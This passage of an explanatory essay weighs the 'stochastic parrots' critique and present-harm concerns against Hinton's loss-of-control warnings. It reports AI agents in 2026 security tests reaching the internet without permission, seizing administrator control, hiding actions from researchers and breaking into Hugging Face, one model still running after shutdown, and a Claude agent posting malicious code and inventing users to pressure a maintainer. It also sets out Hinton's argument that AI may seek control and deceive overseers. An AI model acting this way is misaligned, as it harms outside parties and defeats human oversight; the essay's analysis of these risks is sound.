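They reason that language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that training text contains only the forms. A model can therefore learn which words tend to go together, but nothing in its training connects the words to the things they are about. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with a story about two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to impersonate one of them. Then the other person meets a bear and asks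 how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot work out a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. In lecture slides, Bender adds that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone, because they need interaction.

The paper's reasoning overlooks that a model may have to build some representation of what a text describes in order to predict the text well. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that the network encoded the state of the board, and when they altered that encoding, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when composing a couplet, chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. These results don't show human understanding, but they are hard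 to reconcile with the paper's word "haphazardly" and its statement that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world".

Developers also train today's chatbots beyond word prediction, using people's ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check. In *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the definition, Salvaggio (2026) accepts most of it. He thinks that giving a model a live train timetable changes little, because the train's position still arrives as text. He has the most trouble with the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, since a whole industry tunes it to suit an imagined reader.

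The hardest case for the metaphor came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separate checking programs accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

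Claude had no earlier proof to copy. Bender can answer that "stochastic" already implies that a model recombines its training text without repeating it word for word. She also claims that when a model's output is true or useful, "that's by chance", which is hard to maintain about an argument that the checkers would have rejected for one invalid step. Checking explains part of the success, since a system can make many attempts and keep those that pass, but there are far too many possible steps for haphazard attempts to succeed. Alpöge's guidance explains another part. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that he guided the work over several months and doubts that current AI could have managed it alone.

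Some critics object to the proof on other grounds. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight. That is a fair demand to make of mathematics, but it concerns what readers understand and doesn't settle what Claude does.

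Bender could accept the proof and keep her theory. Lean checks symbols by their form alone, so formal mathematics is where a system that handles only form should do best. But the octopus was supposed to fail when it met a new problem. If manipulating form is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then knowing that a model only manipulates form no longer helps us much in predicting what it will be unable to do.

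The current defence puts less weight on such limits. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not name a single technology, and that neither a huge data set nor a long list of test tasks is good evidence of general ability. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by what people build and use them to do. Ray and Guest (2026), who still find the metaphor useful, say in *Contra Literacy-Laundering* that the issue is not whether the models work but "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". These positions are reasonable, but they would not have helped anyone in 2021 foresee how capable the models were about to become.

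### Which warnings need the claim about meaning

Bender and colleagues argued that work on ever larger models was drawing effort away from better approaches to language understanding and from languages with little text. They distrusted the test scores that made size look like progress, because models could pass by exploiting accidental clues in the tests. In one study they cited, BERT scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, then fell to roughly the level of guessing once the researchers removed the clues. The criticism was sound for the tests of the time but failed as a forecast, since larger models, with the additional training described above, went on to do things that no accidental clue can explain. Nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have achieved with the same money.

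The paper's warnings about energy, biased text and missing documentation do not depend on whether language models understand anything. A data centre uses the same electricity either way, and a model that understood its training text could still absorb the prejudices in it.

The warning about over-trust depends only partly on the claim that models lack meaning. If they lack it altogether, then a reader who finds meaning in their text is always under an illusion, as Bender and colleagues held. But a fluent, false answer was enough to mislead the lawyers who cited invented precedents, and a more capable model may give people less reason to check because it is right more often.

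## Did Hinton warn of the same danger, and does his warning crowd out theirs?

Hinton was mostly warning of a different danger. Gebru, Buolamwini and the others had studied what happens to people when AI systems make mistakes, or when institutions use AI to watch and sort them. Hinton fears systems so capable that nobody can control them.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton expects AI systems to become more capable than people at almost everything, partly because copies of a neural network can each study something different and then pool what they have learned by sharing their connection strengths. People have to pass on knowledge in words, which is far slower.

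To carry out a long task, a system has to divide it into smaller ones, or *subgoals*. Hinton argues that gaining control is a useful subgoal for almost any task, because a system with more computing power and more access can get more done. Staying switched on is useful for the same reason. A system could therefore seek control even if nobody had given it a desire for power or a harmful task.

If the AI were also much more intelligent than its overseers, it could stop them from correcting it by hiding what it was doing or persuading them to leave it alone. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton compared human overseers to a five-year-old supervising an adult. He said that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. In 2025 he had named one exception, a baby controlling its mother.

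Greater intelligence would not solve the problem by itself. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a cleverer one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live better. But Hinton thinks even a benevolent system would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done", and he says today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them.

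This explains why a capable system might seek control, but not how likely it is to do so or to succeed. Developers can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and train it to stay within its instructions. Intelligence alone also doesn't determine who is in charge, since prison guards don't have to be cleverer than the prisoners. Hinton's case depends on AI becoming so much more intelligent than people that such precautions fail.

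Hinton's timetable shortened quickly. In March 2023, before he left Google, he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less and could no longer rule out five. In the transcript *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he laughed when the interviewer asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and would say only that it was "not inconceivable". In late 2024 he told the BBC that the chance was 10% to 20% within 30 years. By September 2026 he was warning that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. That November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He reached all of these estimates by expert judgement rather than calculation.

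Hinton's warnings overlap with the earlier ones. In June 2023 he listed bias and discrimination among six dangers from AI, along with unemployment, echo chambers, fake news, battlefield robots and existential risk. When he received his Nobel Prize in 2024, he said that authoritarian governments were already using AI for mass surveillance, and he asked governments to give such short-term risks urgent attention. He is more relaxed about bias than Buolamwini or Gebru. He argues that developers can measure bias more easily in a machine than in a person, and that the machine need only be less biased than whatever it replaces. The face-analysis audits partly support his view, since error rates fell quickly after Buolamwini and Gebru published their results, but outsiders had to do the measuring.

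Hinton was not the first to warn of losing control either. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take over eventually, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning about subgoals in 2008.

### The distraction hypothesis

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk draws attention or resources away from present harms. Buolamwini made this claim in October 2023. She objected to people playing down existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, because doing so "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Hinton had ranked the harms similarly on CNN.

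In July 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers described in Noema magazine how this might happen. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A few famous scientists could therefore draw everyone's attention to the same subject. The effect should be strongest in a legislature, because it holds few hearings on AI and passes even fewer laws about it. Members who have voted for a bill about superintelligence may feel that they have dealt with AI.

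Whittaker also argues on moral grounds, in an excerpt published as *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, that waiting for a threat that reaches even the most privileged implies that harms to everyone else don't matter until then. The argument was still current in September 2026, when Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, named data centres and AI weapons as the subjects left out of talk about an apocalypse.

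Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on the public. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, and registered their predictions beforehand. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

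Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. In every group of the last and largest experiment, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points.

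One result did suggest crowding out. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had tested many predictions, which makes some striking results likely by chance. After they adjusted for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. When they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference they could not distinguish from no effect.

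The repetition is the better measurement because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, whereas in the second experiment each rated only one of each kind. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely, but a fall of about 0.1 is possible. The repetition included only Americans, while half of the participants in the second experiment were British, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

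The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but they are weaker evidence against Buolamwini. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger highly, but a committee has limited time to divide among them. The participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas legislators hear from lobbyists for years. Buolamwini also objected to people *ranking* the dangers, and a catastrophe can be reported without suggesting that discrimination matters less.

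### What legislators and funders did

Two events in late 2023 give some idea of how institutions behaved. In October, after months of warnings about extinction, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit, a few days later, fits her hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth had to cover harms to democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers had said existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with those harms.

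Funders continued to support work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, about four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for Gebru's research institute, DAIR, rose by about two-thirds. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work, though without a timetable. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also became more frequent after the spring of 2023.

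None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction warnings. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI in general, so present harms could have gained attention but still received a smaller share of it than they would have without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so they may have approved some of these before Hinton spoke. A better test would compare how legislators divide their hearings and staff between the two subjects when extinction is in the news and when it isn't.

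Other forces can matter more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed its requirements on both safety testing and civil rights.

### Gebru's argument in 2026

By autumn 2026 Gebru was putting more weight on how talk of extinction helps companies escape responsibility, though she still said that it distracts people. On 1 October she said that the heads of AI companies were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves so that they could avoid liability under existing laws, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

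Two days earlier, technology executives had signed voluntary safety standards with Trump at the White House. Gebru dismissed the event as a performance in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She said that when executives tell a government that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and disaster if the wrong people do, they are asking the government to leave them alone and keep the technology from their rivals.

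She also said that exaggerating what AI can do is dangerous. Her interviewer mentioned a report that an American military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that an officer discovered the error just before a planned interception. Gebru argued that people use unreliable systems for such work because they have come to believe in a "machine god". If she is right, misplaced trust in a faulty product is a present harm that could start a war.

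Her distrust of these warnings goes back to at least 2015. She told Duran that she asked Elon Musk that year whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he replied that climate change would not kill every human being, but AI could.

The charge of self-interest is plausible for companies that sell AI and help write its rules, but it is not always easy to check. Gebru told The Paper that the laboratories were not ready to sell shares to the public and were using safety as an excuse for delay. Anthropic went public on 19 November, which counts against her claim. Yet Kennedy notes that investors rushed to buy even though the company's head, Dario Amodei, had warned them about bioweapons and human extinction. Such warnings therefore seem to do a company little commercial harm.

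The charge applies less to Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company. He told Kennedy that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it must press on in case China gets there first. He thinks the companies' own offers to slow down are not enough, and he wants the government to have independent evaluators test their models. A warning might also be true even if a company profits from it.

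The philosopher Huw Price had answered an earlier version of the charge in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He criticised a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and accused those who talked about it of serving the industry. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. People accept roughly one serious accident in ten million airline flights, and he thought the acceptable risk should be lower still for AI that threatens the whole species.

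One objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Price replied that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Gebru would not accept those experts' estimates. She told 澎湃新闻 that she does not believe claims from people who have left the laboratories unless they publish papers, data and code. That is a fair standard for a technical claim, but it would rule out many whistleblowers, who cannot publish their employer's data.

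Price's argument shows that Nature was wrong to dismiss the danger. It doesn't show how to divide funding between short-term and long-term risks, which he recommended working on together. He also called it a danger sign when people disrespect a messenger because the message is unwelcome. He was defending scientists who fear extinction, but his warning would also have been useful to Google's managers in 2020.

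### Two readings of the 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without approval for each step) broke into outside companies' computers during security tests. The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) includes a timeline compiled from OpenAI's disclosures.

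On 26 May OpenAI staff saw an agent posting to a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert flagged an improvised board where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, but staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had gained administrator control of an internal tool. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests two days later. Between 10 and 13 July about 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and found one still running on 29 July.

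Nguyen and colleagues see a series of management failures. OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work, and Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that the agents were beyond control. They think investigators who begin by asking why a model misbehaved risk making the company's defence for it. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, makes a similar case and adds that OpenAI's account turned the agents' clipped messages into first-person speech, which made them sound more human. Gebru told The Paper that OpenAI had trained models to exploit weaknesses and tested them without isolating them properly, and that the models did what it had trained them to do. In a comparison from Wired's September interview with her, which Moskovitz (2026) quoted online, nobody asks why a collapsed bridge decided to fall, only who built it so badly.

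Hinton sees an early sign of what he fears in the agents' behavior. He pointed out to his interviewer that the agents, told to exploit a software flaw, had worked out how to cooperate and had hidden what they did from the researchers. At the Toronto lecture, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described another case, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project and invented users to pressure its maintainer. Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

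Some of this disagreement is only about the word "rogue". The security expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Hinton could agree, because his argument requires only that a machine pursue its task by means nobody intended, not that it rebel. The agents' concealment and search for credentials look like the subgoals he describes.

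But the break-ins don't show that people could not correct the agents. OpenAI overrode alerts, chose to resume the tests, and shut the models down once it decided to. Losing track of an agent for several days is alarming, but it isn't a permanent loss of control.

The bridge comparison is right about who is responsible, but it leaves out part of what prevention requires. Engineers can calculate the loads a bridge will bear, and a bridge does not look for ways around its supports. OpenAI's staff had to find out what their agents would try. Somebody has to study the agents' behaviour to prevent the next break-in, and doing so need not excuse the company.

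So far, talk of rogue agents has not stopped the authorities from acting. By early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. These actions count against the strongest version of Gebru's claim, although no court has yet held the company liable. They are little help in judging whether such talk distracts from discrimination, because the investigations are about hacking.

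Both readings support several of the same rules. Companies should isolate dangerous tests, stop them when an alarm goes off, and report break-ins promptly. Outsiders should examine the most powerful systems before release. Hinton compares this to American regulators checking that medicines are safe. Gebru also wants time for thorough testing but disputes who should do it. She says METR, which examined the Hugging Face incident, is too close to the companies' investors and social circles to be independent, and she would bring in experienced security specialists. METR acknowledged that its report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

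Protecting employees who object would also help both sides. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and Nguyen and colleagues say they had raised alarms about its internal processes. OpenAI says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns, according to the Associated Press.

The two sides disagree about what else the law should do. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested because of a false face match, needed limits on how the police use a system that was working as its makers intended. Rules that keep agents inside a test environment would not have helped him. Lawsuits, which Gebru wants companies to face, come after the damage. That can work for a faulty product but not for extinction, so Hinton needs a regulator that can refuse approval in advance.
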